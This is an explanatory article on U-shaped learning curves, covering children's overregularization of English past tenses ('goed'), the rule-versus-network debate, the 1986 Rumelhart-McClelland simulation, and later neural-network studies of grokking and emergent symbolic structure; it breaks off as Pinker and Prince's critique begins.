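# What U-shaped learning curves reveal about rule acquisition in neural networks

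## The English past tense and the dispute over rules

Many children who are learning English say "went" at first, then "goed" for a time, and then "went" again. A plot of how often such a child gets the past tense of "go" right, against the child's age, starts high, falls and climbs back. Psychologists call this a U-shaped curve. The error in the middle is overregularization: the child applies the regular pattern of the language to a word that is an exception to it, and comes out with "goed", "comed" or "holded". (The term has nothing to do with "regularization" in machine learning.)

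Since 1986 researchers have argued over what this error shows. Some take it as a sign that the child has acquired a mental rule. Others hold that a neural network, a learning system with no explicit rules, can produce the same curve. The argument began with children and has since spread to artificial networks, whose internal workings researchers can inspect.

English suits this dispute because it marks the past tense in two ways. Regular verbs add -ed, and irregular verbs, which Marcus, Ullman and colleagues (1990) put at about 180 in *Overregularization*, form the past tense differently. Some change a vowel (come, came), some change more than that (teach, taught), "go" takes its past tense from a different word, and "cut" stays the same. Many fall into small families, such as ring and rang, sing and sang. Linguists and modellers call a task like this quasiregular, meaning that it has a dominant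 pattern with systematic exceptions. The exceptions are few but used constantly. In one standard frequency count, the ten most common English verbs are all irregular, so children hear "went" and "came" early and often.

### Why a child who gets worse is interesting

Practice normally improves performance, so a child who simply copied adult speech would grow steadily surer of "went". Children who say "goed" must have made it up, because parents do not say it. Theorists were struck that children start saying "goed" after they have already used "went" correctly. As Marcus and colleagues recount, the psychologists Brian MacWhinney, in 1978, and Steven Pinker, in 1984, explained this sequence by separating rote memory from rule learning. Children can memorize "went" from the start, but they need to collect enough regular forms before they can abstract a rule, which they then apply to the exceptions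 too.

Children's recovery from these errors also needs explaining, because parents seldom correct them and correction may have little effect. In one recorded exchange, a child says that the teacher "holded" the baby rabbits. The adult twice uses "held" in a follow-up question, but the child keeps saying "holded".

Errors like these were one reason to credit children with a rule. Another came from a 1958 experiment, reported in *The Child's Learning of English Morphology*, for which Berko invented words that no child could have heard. Berko reasoned that a child who knows that the plural of "witch" is "witches" may have memorized it, but a child who says that two of a creature called a "gutch" are "gutches" must know something more general. For the past tense, the experimenter showed a picture of a man swinging an object and said that he knows how to "rick", that he is ricking, and that he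 did the same thing yesterday. The child had to finish the sentence "Yesterday he ...". Berko tested 61 first-graders and 33 preschoolers, aged four to seven, and used the answers of 12 college-educated adults as the standard. Fourteen of the preschoolers took only half the items.

Given the invented verbs "rick" and "bing", 73% of the children said "ricked" and 78% said "binged". Half of the adults, influenced by "ring, rang", said "bang" or "bung" for "bing", but only one of the 86 children did.

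Textbook summaries tend to leave out Berko's less tidy results. Only 33% of the children produced "motted" from "mot", although 73% produced the real word "melted", which takes the same ending. Most of the others left "mot" unchanged. Only 36% produced "gutches", the plural on which Berko based the argument. The children clearly generalized, but not in the way the rule "add -ed to any verb" would predict. They may have had a narrower rule than adults have, as Berko concluded for the plurals, or something more graded than a rule.

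### Three stages

The standard description of the whole sequence comes from *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), in which the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland set out to reproduce it in a computer simulation. They divided it into three stages. In Stage 1 the child uses a handful of past-tense verbs correctly. A typical list might be came, got, gave, looked, needed, took and went, of which only two are regular. In Stage 2 the child knows many more verbs, most of them regular, can inflect invented ones, and makes errors on verbs that were correct before. In Stage 3 the correct irregular forms return, while new verbs still take the regular ending.

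| Type of verb | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early verbs, such as "go" | Correct | Regularized | Correct |
| Regular verbs | – | Correct | Correct |
| Other irregular verbs | – | Regularized | Correct or regularized |
| Invented verbs | – | Regularized | Regularized |

Only the top row, which covers the early exceptions, is U-shaped. The regular and invented verbs show no dip, so anyone looking for the curve has to score the early exceptions separately.

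Rumelhart and McClelland warned that their table makes the process look neater than it is. Correct forms never disappear in Stage 2. The same child may use the correct form and errors like "goed" and "wented" in a single conversation, and the transition from Stage 2 to Stage 3 takes years. The errors are also much rarer than the word "regularized" in the table suggests. Marcus and colleagues later found a median error rate of 2.5% for irregular past-tense forms.

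### The two positions

Rumelhart and McClelland argued against what they called the "explicit inaccessible rule" view, which holds that the rules of a language are stored in the head as propositions that the language system consults but the speaker cannot recite. They proposed that behaviour can be lawful without any stored rule. They took the example of a honeycomb from the psychologist Elizabeth Bates. A simple rule describes its regular pattern of cells, but the pattern comes from balls of wax pressing against each other. They thought rules were useful for describing what speakers do, and denied only that the rules must also be part of the mechanism. Their simulated network turned the sound of a verb's stem into the sound of its past tense with no list of words and no rule, and it also went through a dip in performance. The general position, known as the single-network account, is that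 one system with no explicit rule produces both "walked" and "went".

Marcus and colleagues defended the dual-route account, in which irregular forms come from memory and regular forms from a rule. When a speaker needs the past tense of "go", retrieving "went" from memory blocks the rule. If the speaker fails to retrieve "went", the rule applies by default and produces "goed".

Blocking alone would not produce a U-shaped curve, because a child who already had "went" in memory and whose blocking worked perfectly would never say "goed". The account therefore also assumes that memory sometimes fails. Children have heard each irregular form fewer times than adults have, so they fail to retrieve it more often. When this happens before they have learned the rule, they leave the verb bare ("Yesterday I come"), and afterwards they say "comed". The errors fade as memory strengthens. Adults make the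 same error with rare verbs. Most people asked for the past tense of "shend", an old verb meaning to shame, would say "shended" instead of "shent".

The two camps partly agree about irregular verbs. In Pinker's version of the dual route, memory for these verbs works by association, much as a network does, which is how he explains slips such as "brang" for "brought". The camps disagree about whether regular verbs need anything beyond association. Proponents of the dual route say they need an operation that applies to any verb, whatever it sounds like or means.

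*Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections* (McClelland and Patterson, 2002) compared the predictions of the two accounts. If there is a symbolic rule, children should acquire it suddenly and apply it uniformly to every verb, and brain damage or a genetic defect should be able to remove it while sparing the exceptions. A single network should learn gradually, be influenced by the verb's sound and meaning, and have no separate part to lose. McClelland and Patterson judged that the evidence favoured the network on all three counts, though they were parties to the dispute. The prediction about suddenness looks the weakest, since a child might grasp a rule in a moment and still take a year to use it reliably.

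### How a network learns

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by links. Each link has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A unit adds up the signals it receives, each multiplied by the weight of its link, and the total determines its own activity. The network learns by changing the weights. In the 1986 simulation, the learning procedure slightly raised the weights from the active input units if an output unit stayed off when it should have come on, and lowered them if the unit came on when it should have stayed off.

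Most modern networks learn by gradient descent, a more general form of the same idea. The training loss is a number that measures how wrong the network is on its training data. For every weight, gradient descent calculates how steeply the loss would rise or fall if the weight increased slightly, then moves the weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. A weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η is a small step size. Training repeats this thousands or millions of times. A language model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word in a text, and its loss is high when it gave a low probability to what actually came next. The loss is an average over all the training data, so a large change in performance on a few rare items may hardly affect it.

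A network can reach a low training loss by memorizing its examples without finding a pattern. To check for this, researchers set some data aside before training and test the network on it afterwards. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on arithmetic tables with some entries missing. For one complicated formula, the networks memorized the entries they were trained on but never learned to fill in the blanks, even when only 5% of the table was missing. Filling in the blanks correctly would have shown generalization, which Berko tested in children by using invented words.

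Researchers also save checkpoints, copies of the network from particular moments in training. Unlike someone studying a child, an experimenter can then return to any saved stage, test the network as many times as needed without teaching it anything, and examine its internal workings.

### What "it has learned a rule" can mean

People who say that a network has learned a rule may mean only that it correctly handles items that were absent from training. Both sides of the past-tense dispute agree that children have a rule in this sense. For a long time, many cognitive scientists also took such behaviour as a sign of symbols in the head. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that this inference no longer works, because modern networks show much of the same flexibility. In their view, a symbolic system may correctly describe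 the problem a learner is solving and still tell us little about the steps the learner takes to solve it. The honeycomb example illustrated a similar point four decades earlier.

A stronger claim is that the network contains a mechanism that computes the pattern. Test scores cannot establish this, as Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) illustrate in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*. They trained a network on 17-line programs in which a variable might equal a number or another variable, so finding the value of w could mean following w = j, then j = k, then k = 2. Accuracy on held-out programs was about 12% early on, when the network had learned only that the answer is a digit. It then jumped to 56%, when the network was mostly picking the number from the first or second line of the program, a shortcut that often worked because of how the programs were generated.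 From the score alone, this shortcut might look like a half-learned rule. The network followed the chains only later, as accuracy rose above 99%.

To show that the network did so, the researchers changed the number at the start of a chain, recorded the network's internal activity on the altered program, and copied pieces of that activity into a run on the original program. If the output switched to the new number, the copied piece was carrying the value. This let them trace the value from one link of the chain to the next. The network had kept its early shortcut and built the general mechanism on top of it.

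The strongest claim is that the network manipulates explicit symbols and variables. In the dual-route account, people do this, using a rule with a slot for "verb" that any verb can fill. Evidence for the claim would have to show that the network has separate internal parts for the slot and its filler, and that these combine freely. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) come closest to showing this in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They wrote an equation that builds a network's internal state from words paired with grammatical roles, and used it to edit the states of GPT-OSS, an open language model from OpenAI. After one edit, the model processed "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" as though the lawyer were the clever one. The average success rate across 31 kinds of edit was 0.903. For most tasks, the equation also worked on pairings of word and role that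 were left out when it was fitted, which would be hard to explain if the network stored each pairing as a separate item.

McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks approximate symbol systems without exactly being them, a position between doing away with symbols and saying that networks merely implement them. One could object that the missing tenth comes from errors in their equation and is not evidence about the network. They partly answer this with a second network, trained to reconstruct sentences from GPT-OSS's internal states, which scored 0.71 on the real states and 0.96 on the tidied-up symbolic versions. This suggests that the symbolic structure is present but blurred. They leave open how that structure arises during training, a question that requires learning curves.

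### Four curves that are easy to confuse

Four shapes recur in research on learning curves. They are hard to tell apart by a curve's outline alone, so it helps to know which items were scored.

The score that dips and recovers measures only exceptions. Sabatelli (2026), in *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*, reproduced the "went, goed, went" pattern in a task without language. A network learned to trace a smooth wave, except over one short stretch where the correct answer was 0.8 above the wave. About 15% of the training examples came from that stretch, and this proportion stayed constant throughout training. The network's answers there rose to about 0.65 above the wave, sank to 0.43, and then approached 0.8, while its error on the regular points kept falling. The drop resembles "goed" because the answers moved towards the regular pattern. The dip almost disappeared when a different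 regular curve replaced the wave.

In a sudden rise, unlike a U-shaped curve, performance does not get worse along the way. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) documents a sudden rise in language models, using a score for how much the earlier part of a text helps the model predict the later part. The score is measured on ordinary text, which is not divided into regular and exceptional items. It improves sharply within a short window early in training. In the same window, the loss drops faster than before or after, and certain copying components form inside the network. The two jumps that Wu and colleagues saw on held-out programs also have this shape.

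In delayed generalization, or grokking, a network does well on its training examples long before it does well on held-out examples. In the best-known run by Power and colleagues, the network was nearly perfect on its training equations within 1,000 steps but took close to a million to do as well on the held-out ones. This long delay makes the case unusual, since a plot of the held-out score alone would look like any other sudden rise.

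The last shape is a rise followed by a loss. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, followed a small language model as it learned that a girl's name calls for "she". They tested it on held-out items such as "Sue cried because", where the name points to "she" but the training text as a whole favours "he". Accuracy reached 0.94 by step 925 but was near zero by step 3,500. The model still scored 1.00 on items such as "Tom cried because", where both the name and the training text favour "he", and the drop was not visible in the training loss. Up to that point the curve matches the first half of a U, so a researcher with only the early checkpoints could not have told the two shapes apart. The rule had not returned when training ended at step 4,400.

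## What recordings of children's speech show

Most of the figures on how often children say things like "goed" come from the Child Language Data Exchange System (CHILDES), an archive of transcripts of children talking at home and elsewhere. For *Overregularization in language acquisition* (1992), Marcus, Pinker and colleagues searched it for irregular past tenses. Their monograph is the final version of the 1990 report and covers 83 children and 11,521 utterances, up from 69 and 11,514. The median error rate was 2.5% in both versions.

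Four children, Adam, Eve, Sarah and Abe, matter most because researchers recorded them for long enough to show change. Many of the others contributed only a session or two. The psychologist Roger Brown made Adam, Eve and Sarah famous in the 1970s. Adam's and Sarah's transcripts run from the age of two to five, but Eve's stop at two years and three months. Abe's father, the psychologist Stan Kuczaj, recorded him about once a week for two and a half years.

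### Counting the errors

For most of the children, Marcus and colleagues had a program list every irregular past form and every word ending in -ed, and then removed what did not belong. "Seed", for example, is usually a noun and only occasionally a wrong past tense of "see". They dropped verbs like "put", which are the same in the present and the past, for most children and checked them by hand for Adam, Eve and Sarah. "Got" was ambiguous, since a child who says "I got an ice cream cone" may mean "I have one". To check the program, they compared its error rates for Abe's 66 verbs with those from a hand count. The two sets correlated at 0.81, and at 0.98 for verbs he had used at least ten times.

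They calculated the error rate as

overregularizations ÷ (overregularizations + correct irregular past forms).

Both "goed" and "wented" count as errors. Marcus and colleagues left out bare verbs, as in "Yesterday I come", because they wanted to know which past form children choose once they have decided to use one. A child who says "came" once and leaves "come" bare nine times therefore scores 100%. The high scores at the left of the U mean that young children rarely say "comed", even though they may not have mastered the past tense.

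### How deep the dip goes

Of the 25 children in the 1990 report who had their own transcripts, only three had error rates above 8%: Naomi with 9%, April with 13% and Abe with 23%. A child with a low average could still have gone through a short period of frequent errors. For example, a child who made no errors for 28 months and then got 96% wrong for one month would average 3.3%. So Marcus and colleagues also looked at each month separately. The error rate in the worst month was 6% for Adam, 12% for Sarah, 21% for Eve and 50% for Abe. They found no stage at which errors outnumbered correct forms, although many textbooks had described one.

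Errors on a single verb could be spread over years rather than confined to a brief period. Adam's first error was on "feel", at two years and eleven months, and he made another error on that verb in his last recording, more than two years later. The error rate falls very slowly with age. Marcus (1996), in *Why do children say “breaked”?*, reports rates of 4.2% for preschoolers, 2.5% for first-graders and 1% for fourth-graders. Adults make such errors about once in 25,000 opportunities.

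Experiments give much higher overregularization rates than recordings do. In one of Kuczaj's experiments, three- and four-year-olds overregularized 29% of the time and five- and six-year-olds 49%. But in such experiments the adult says the verb first ("This is a girl who knows how to swing"), which may prompt the child to add -ed to the bare form. Abe's conversations offer some support for this. An adult had used the bare verb beforehand in 10.4% of the cases where he made an error, against 4.4% of those where he got the same verb right. Rates from experiments and recordings should not be plotted on the same curve.

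### Whether the early period was really free of errors

If errors are this rare, a short recording may contain none by luck. If a child has always gotten a verb wrong 5% of the time, the probability that ten recorded uses are all correct is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With a hundred recorded uses, it falls to 0.6%. A plot of ten correct uses followed by a larger sample with a few errors would make the child appear to be getting worse, even though the error rate had not changed.

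Marcus and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the five children whose recordings began early enough. For each child, they used the error rate across all the transcripts to calculate how likely the child was to produce so many correct forms before the first error.

| Child | Correct forms before the first error | Overall error rate | Probability of such a run if the rate never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
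| Adam | 424 | 1.8% | 0.0006 |
| Sarah | 253 | 3.1% | 0.0004 |
| Allison | 30 | 6.1% | 0.15 |
| Naomi | 16 | 8.7% | 0.23 |
| Eve | 8 | 7.3% | 0.54 |

Adam and Sarah really did get worse. For the other three, the recordings are too thin to tell.

The calculation treats each utterance as an independent draw, but a child who says "came" is likely to say it again a moment later. If utterances occurred in matching pairs, the probability for Adam and for Sarah would rise to about 2% each, and if they occurred in matching threes, to between 7% and 8%. It would still be unlikely for both children to get these results by chance.

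A change in vocabulary is harder to rule out. The earliest verbs may have been easy ones, and the errors may have begun when the children started using harder verbs. Marcus and colleagues report that 15 of the 23 verbs that Adam overregularized, and 15 of Sarah's 26, had appeared earlier in their correct form, so the errors were not confined to new verbs. But a small, constant error rate would also produce correct uses followed later by errors, and Marcus and colleagues raise this objection to someone else's count. The evidence for the left arm of the U therefore consists of two long runs from two children.

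### What sets the errors off

Children first make errors such as "comed" at about the time they begin to mark the past tense reliably. The 1990 report measured this on irregular verbs, while *Overregularization in language acquisition* ties it to regular ones, with the errors appearing when children stop saying "Yesterday I walk". According to Marcus, Adam put -ed on regular verbs that needed it 8% of the time before his first error and 73% of the time afterwards. Sarah went from 44% to 85%, and Eve from 11% to 66%.

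Marcus takes this as a sign that the errors depend on acquiring a rule. But a network would probably also show much the same timing, because any learner that does not yet add -ed to "walk" has no pattern to apply to "come".

The two camps disagree about why children start getting irregular verbs wrong. In the 1986 simulation, accuracy on irregular verbs dipped after the training list suddenly gained many regular verbs. If children's errors have the same cause, they should follow a rise in the share of regular verbs among those that children hear or know. Because it is not obvious what counts as a learning event for a child, Marcus and colleagues tested this with three counts: the verbs adults said to the children, the verbs the children said, and the different verbs the children had used so far.

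| Measure (before the first error → during the error period) | Adam | Eve | Sarah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular share of the verbs adults said | 26% → 26% | 26% → 22% | 23% → 23% |
| Regular share of the verbs the child said | 36% → 32% | 49% → 27% | 24% → 28% |
| New regular verbs per month | 11.6 → 6.6 | 12.0 → 11.3 | 10.2 → 7.2 |

Regular verbs never dominate conversation, because people keep using "go", "come" and "take" however many other verbs they know. A network can adapt to any fixed mixture of verbs, so an influx of new regular verbs should cause the errors. But the last row, which is the most important, shows that these children were learning new regular verbs more slowly once the errors had begun.

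The figures in that row can mislead, because a running total of words slows down by itself as each new recording contains fewer words that the researcher has not already counted. Marcus and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from ecology. Suppose a researcher traps 50 squirrels, paints their tails orange and releases them. If 10 of the next 50 trapped have orange tails, the first catch was about a fifth of the population, so the forest holds about 250. Verbs that reappear in later transcripts can serve as the marked squirrels. Marcus and colleagues used a refined version of the method that allows for rare verbs, which are harder to catch. On these estimates, the regular share of Adam's vocabulary grew a little faster during the error period than before it, the only comparison that favoured the idea. Sarah's grew far more slowly, by 0.4 percentage points per interval against 8.3 before,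 and Eve had too few early recordings to compare.

This is good evidence that spurts of regular verbs do not drive the errors from month to month, but weaker evidence about whether the errors depend on a threshold. In the month before each child's first error, regular verbs already made up between 55% and 63% of the child's running total of verbs. Errors might begin some time after regular verbs become the majority, however fast their number grows. The Tolerance Principle, a mathematical proposal about how many exceptions a rule can have, also relies on a threshold.

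### Which verbs go wrong

Children tend to make fewer errors on verbs that their parents use often in the past tense. The correlation between how often parents used a verb in the past tense and how often the child got it wrong was −0.45 for Abe. It was negative for all 18 other children tested, with an average of −0.33.

Similar-sounding verbs matter too, though much less. If "sting, stung" has frequent relatives such as "swing, swung", children are slightly less likely to say "stinged". The average correlation across ten children was −0.08, which was statistically reliable. Marcus and colleagues then looked for the opposite effect. If regular verbs are stored in the same network, then "heal, healed" and "peel, peeled" should pull "feel" towards "feeled". They found an average correlation of 0.04, or 0.05 with a looser definition of similarity, and neither differed reliably from zero.

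Much of the case for two separate systems depends on this contrast, but the correlations are small, and both correlations in the second pair are in the direction expected from a single network. Finding one weak effect and failing to find another does not show that the two differ.

### From a failed search to "comed"

Marcus and colleagues explain these findings with the dual-route account, in which a child says "comed" after failing to retrieve "came" from memory, so nothing blocks the rule that adds "-ed". On this account, the differences between verbs come from memory. A child is more likely to retrieve "came" after hearing it often, and slightly more likely if similar irregular verbs reinforce the memory.

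The child must also know that a verb has to show past tense, which explains why errors are missing at the start. Suppose that memory fails 4% of the time, but a young child tries to mark the past only 10% of the time. Errors would then occur in 0.4% of past-tense contexts, too rarely to appear in most recordings. Abe fits this pattern. At two and a half, he left 41% of his irregular verbs bare and had an error rate of 2.4%. In the samples from age three onwards, he left none bare, and his error rate ranged from 4.2% to 45%.

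Explaining "wented" requires the extra assumption that the child recalls "went" but not that it is already a past tense, and so treats it as a plain verb.

This explanation is simple and testable. It predicts that once a child knows "came", errors on that verb will be occasional slips.

### The case against the low rate

*More overregularizations after all* (2000), by the psychologist Michael Maratsos, accepts that overall rates are low but argues that they mean little. The overall rate pools every use of every verb, so a few very common verbs largely determine it. In the 1990 report's table for Abe, "say" has 280 uses and only three errors. The 40 verbs he used fewer than ten times have about 150 uses in total, and well over half of those were errors. Adam's overall rate was 3.6% on Maratsos's scoring, but his rate on such rarely recorded verbs was 54%.

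Marcus and colleagues had excluded these verbs because a rate based on three or four uses is unreliable. Maratsos replies that the average of 22 such rates is much more reliable than any one of them.

Sparse recordings make the problem worse. Adam was recorded for about 45 minutes a week. If he talked for 40 hours a week, the recordings caught about 2% of what he said, and each recorded use of a word represents about 50 actual uses. Suppose a child has to hear an irregular form 50 times before settling on it, and until then wavers between the two forms, at first using the wrong one half the time. Suppose also that he hears the irregular form about as often as he says it. A verb that appears 100 times in three years of recordings would have been used about 5,000 times, or about 32 times a week. The wavering would end in less than two weeks, and the recordings would contain about one use from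 it, so a real period of confusion would barely affect the overall error rate.

Maratsos calls this kind of explanation competition. The child treats "comed" and "came" as alternatives, and "came" eventually replaces "comed" because it is the only one that other people say. Competition also produces low overall error rates, so the low rates are not evidence against it. Tracking errors on a verb after the child first uses it correctly could distinguish competition from blocking, because blocking predicts a sharp drop in errors and competition predicts a slow one.

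The best evidence comes from Abe, who used "ate" in the first month of recording but went on saying "eated" for months. Errors declined slowly like this for eight of his 15 most frequent verbs. Three others, including "come", never clearly improved, and three were almost always right. Errors dropped sharply only for "fall". Marcus and colleagues had called Abe's verbs chaotic and treated him as an outlier, but Maratsos found no sign that he had trouble retrieving words. Abe was fluent and scored well on a vocabulary test. He had begun using regular past tenses unusually early, which on a competition account would make "comed" a stronger competitor to "came".

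Defenders of blocking can answer that the memory for a new form may take hundreds of uses to become dependable. Maratsos grants that this would save the account, but it would also make blocking impossible to distinguish from competition. He also reports that Pinker had publicly conceded that blocking with retrieval failure could not explain Abe's speech.

### A denser recording

One remedy was to record more speech. In *A Dense Corpus Study of Past Tense and Plural Overregularization in English*, Maslen, Theakston and colleagues (2004) analysed 330 hours of one boy, whom they call Brian, talking with his mother between the ages of two and four. For the first 14 months he was recorded for about five hours a week, which they estimate captured 8–10% of everything he said.

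Brian's overall error rate was 7.81%, but it reached 43.5% in his worst week or so, just before he turned three. The average rate was 23.1% for verbs recorded fewer than ten times, about 14% for those recorded between 10 and 99 times, and 1.85% for the four most frequent verbs. The middle group's errors are hard to explain by blocking, because Brian had probably used each of these verbs in the past tense at least a hundred times and heard it far more often, yet he still got about one in seven uses wrong.

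In Brian's recordings, one verb, "go", appeared to follow a U-shaped curve by itself. He used "went" 21 times with no errors, then had about two months with 35 correct uses and 11 errors, followed by about 136 more correct uses with no errors. By the time of his first error, his mother had said "went" 1,040 times in the recordings. The test that Marcus and colleagues used on Adam leaves little doubt about Brian's recovery, but his early run without errors could be due to chance. His overall error rate on "go" was 5.4%, and at that rate 21 correct uses in a row would happen by chance about 31% of the time.

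Maslen and colleagues use Brian's speech to make two further arguments against blocking. First, ten of his 11 errors on "drive" were "droved", which he could not have said without retrieving "drove". Blocking could allow this if a child can retrieve the form but not its tense, but that is a strained explanation for ten errors on one verb. The second argument compares nouns with verbs. Regular plurals vastly outnumber irregular ones like "feet", and Brian began to overregularize nouns three months before verbs. His verb errors became continuous at two years and ten months, just after regular verbs had overtaken irregular ones in his speech. Both facts suggest that the number of regular words matters, which Marcus had denied, partly because of evidence from German plurals.

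Brian is only one child, however. His error rate would be among the highest in the earlier study of 25 children, and nobody can say how much of that comes from the denser recording and how much from Brian himself. He was still right more than nine times out of ten overall.

### Why the errors do not identify the mechanism

Both sides could accept a fair amount of this evidence. Correct forms outnumber errors in nearly every month of nearly every child's recordings, children make fewer errors on frequent verbs than on rare ones, and at least two children got worse before they got better. None of these findings requires a rule. Marcus concedes that overextending a pattern does not by itself show that a rule produced the error, since the 1986 network made such errors without one. Maratsos, in turn, concedes that competition could take place between a rule and a memory, or inside a network, so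 evidence for competition would not settle whether children use rules.

Some of the evidence for two systems comes from the kinds of error children avoid, rather than from error rates. In "she did me a favour", "did" is a main verb, and in "did she go?" it is an auxiliary, a helper to another verb. The linguist Karin Stromswold examined 40,000 child sentences containing "do", "have" and "be". Marcus and colleagues report that children overregularized these verbs at the usual rates when using them as main verbs, but never when using them as auxiliaries. A network that receives only the sound of a verb, as the 1986 one did, cannot tell the two uses apart. A network that also received the verb's grammatical role might, so the finding counts against that design, not against single networks in general.

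Recordings also don't show how much each likely cause contributes to the U-shaped curve, because several changes happen within the same few months: children hear each irregular verb more often, learn more regular verbs and begin to mark tense reliably. Separating these causes would require training the same learner several times on different mixtures of verbs, which is possible only in simulation.

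## Simulations of past-tense learning, 1986 to the 1990s

An experimenter can choose which verbs a simulated learner is trained on, how often and in what order, and can repeat the training with one thing changed. Rumelhart and McClelland, the first to model the past tense this way, changed the list of verbs partway through training, and much of the argument over the next ten years was about that change.

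### Inside the 1986 network

Their network had 460 input units for the sound of a verb's stem and 460 output units for the sound of its past tense, with no hidden layer between them. Every input unit was connected to every output unit, which made 211,600 weights, all starting at zero.

Words are hard to represent in such a design because a set of on/off units has no order, and "pit" and "tip" contain the same sounds. Rumelhart and McClelland solved this by splitting each word into overlapping triples, so that "came" becomes (start, k, long a), (k, long a, m) and (long a, m, end). The 35 sounds they distinguished would give 42,875 triples, not counting those at the edges of words, which was far too many units for their computers. They therefore classified sounds by a few coarse features, such as whether a sound is a vowel or is made at the back of the mouth, and let each unit stand for a triple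 of features. One unit, for example, turns on whenever a vowel comes between two consonants that block the mouth, as in "came" and many other words. They also turned on most of the units that nearly matched, so that what the network learned about one verb would apply to similar-sounding verbs.

Each output unit added up the weights from the active input units and came on with a probability that rose with the total:

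P(on) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(net − θ)/T))

Here net is the total, θ is a threshold that the network also learns, and T sets how random the unit is. Rumelhart and McClelland set T at 200 and changed each weight by only 1 at a time. They noted that the randomness slows learning, so the regular verbs interfere with the irregular ones for longer.

Training began with ten very frequent verbs, eight of them irregular, including "come", "go" and "take", and two regular, "look" and "live". After ten cycles through this list, Rumelhart and McClelland added 410 less frequent verbs, 334 of them regular, and ran 190 more cycles through all 420. The regular share of the list jumped from 20% to 80% between one cycle and the next.

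For the first ten cycles the network did equally well on the regular and irregular verbs in the original list. From the eleventh, its accuracy fell on the irregular verbs but not on the regular ones. To find out what errors it was making, Rumelhart and McClelland gave it a fixed set of candidates for each verb, such as "gave", "give", "gived" and "gaved", and calculated how well each one accounted for the active output units. From about cycle 11 to cycle 30, the two regularized forms together scored higher than the correct one. The correct form then recovered slowly, and by the end the network made almost no errors on its 420 verbs.

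This curve comes from a single run, which took 260 hours of computer time, and from what was in effect a multiple-choice test. Rumelhart and McClelland estimated that letting the network choose freely among all strings of sounds throughout training would have taken more than three years.

The network also matched some findings about children that had played no part in its design. It tended to leave verbs ending in t or d unchanged, as preschoolers do. As training went on, errors like "gaved" became more common relative to errors like "gived", a shift that Kuczaj had reported in older children. The network regularized verbs like "know" and "see" the most, and verbs like "feel" and "catch", whose past tenses end in t, the least. Joan Bybee and Dan Slobin had found much the same order in preschoolers' speech. Because nobody could say which stretch of training corresponded to which age, Rumelhart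 and McClelland compared the children with several stretches, and the order matched best in the earliest one.

### Why the early verbs got worse

To explain the dip, they built a second network with only eight input and eight output units. It learned 18 patterns, of which 17 followed a rule and one broke it. They first trained it on the exception and one regular pattern, until each output unit was right nearly 90% of the time. Then they trained it on all 18. After ten rounds, the network was regularizing the exception. After 40, it still got the exception wrong more than half the time, and it took several hundred rounds to get it right almost always.

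The mechanism is easiest to see in a model small enough to work by hand. The output for each verb is the sum of a weight s, shared by all verbs, and a weight specific to that verb. The target is +1 for a regular verb and −1 for an irregular one, so an irregular verb with an output above zero counts as overregularized. All weights start at zero. At each step, each verb's own weight moves by a small fraction of that verb's error, and s moves by the same fraction of the sum of all the verbs' errors.

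Suppose the model first learns four irregular verbs and one regular verb perfectly. The shared weight settles at −0.5 because most of the verbs are irregular. Each irregular verb's own weight also settles at −0.5, so the two weights add up to the correct value, −1. Then 20 regular verbs are added, with the fraction set at 0.02.

| Steps after the new verbs arrive | Shared weight | Irregular verb's own weight | Output for irregular verbs | Output for new regular verbs |
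|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −1.00 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.10 | −0.50 | −0.40 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.39 | −0.51 | −0.12 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.53 | −0.53 | about 0 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.59 | −0.55 | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.65 | −0.67 | −0.02 | 0.75 |
| 120 | 0.65 | −1.55 | −0.89 | 0.97 |

The new verbs all move the shared weight in the same direction, so it changes by 0.02 × 20 × 1.5 = 0.6 in the first step. That weight had supplied half of the output for the irregular verbs. Each irregular verb recovers only as its own weight grows, and that weight changes only in response to that verb's error. The fall therefore takes four steps, and the recovery takes more than a hundred.

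The irregular verb's own weight never moves in the wrong direction, so the model does not forget "went" in the ordinary sense. What it had learned about the verb was right only while the other verbs in training were the early ones. Rumelhart and McClelland said the same of their eight-unit network.

If all 25 verbs are present from the start, the learner gets the irregular verbs wrong at the first step, with an output of +0.32. The output rises to about +0.5 before falling. The learner still overregularizes and recovers, but it has no early period of correct answers. In a learner this simple, the left arm of the U comes entirely from the order in which the learner receives the verbs.

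### Verbs the network had never met

Rumelhart and McClelland tested the network on 86 real but less frequent verbs that it had not seen in training, 72 regular and 14 irregular, instead of Berko's invented ones. More than 90% of its output units were in the correct state for the 86 verbs overall, and almost 85% for the irregular ones. For this test they did let the network produce its own answers, which took another 28 hours. They counted any form with a strength of at least 0.2 as a response, so one verb could have several responses.

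For 48 of the regular verbs, the network gave only the correct response. For 12 others, the correct form was one of two or three responses. The remaining 12 had no correct response. For six of these (jump, pump, soak, warm, trail and glare), no response reached the threshold, and for the other six the network gave only wrong answers, such as "slept" for "slip". The network never produced the wrong version of the regular ending, which sounds like t in "walked" and like d in "jogged".

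The model regularized most of the irregular verbs, giving "catched" and "digged", as one would expect since its training had not included "caught" or "dug". It also produced "wept" and "clung" alongside "weeped" and "clinged", presumably because it had been trained on verbs like "sleep" and "swing".

Some of the model's answers were very strange, such as "membled" for "mail" and "toureder" for "tour", though in both cases the correct form was also above the threshold. The model added the past-tense ending twice to seven verbs, as in "typeded" for "type". Rumelhart and McClelland suspected that people sometimes double the ending too, and offered this as a prediction.

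### Pinker and Prince's objections

Pinker and Prince wrote the longest and most influential reply, *On Language and Connectionism* (1988). They praised the simulation for being explicit enough to test, then examined it part by part. Some of their objections are much stronger than others.

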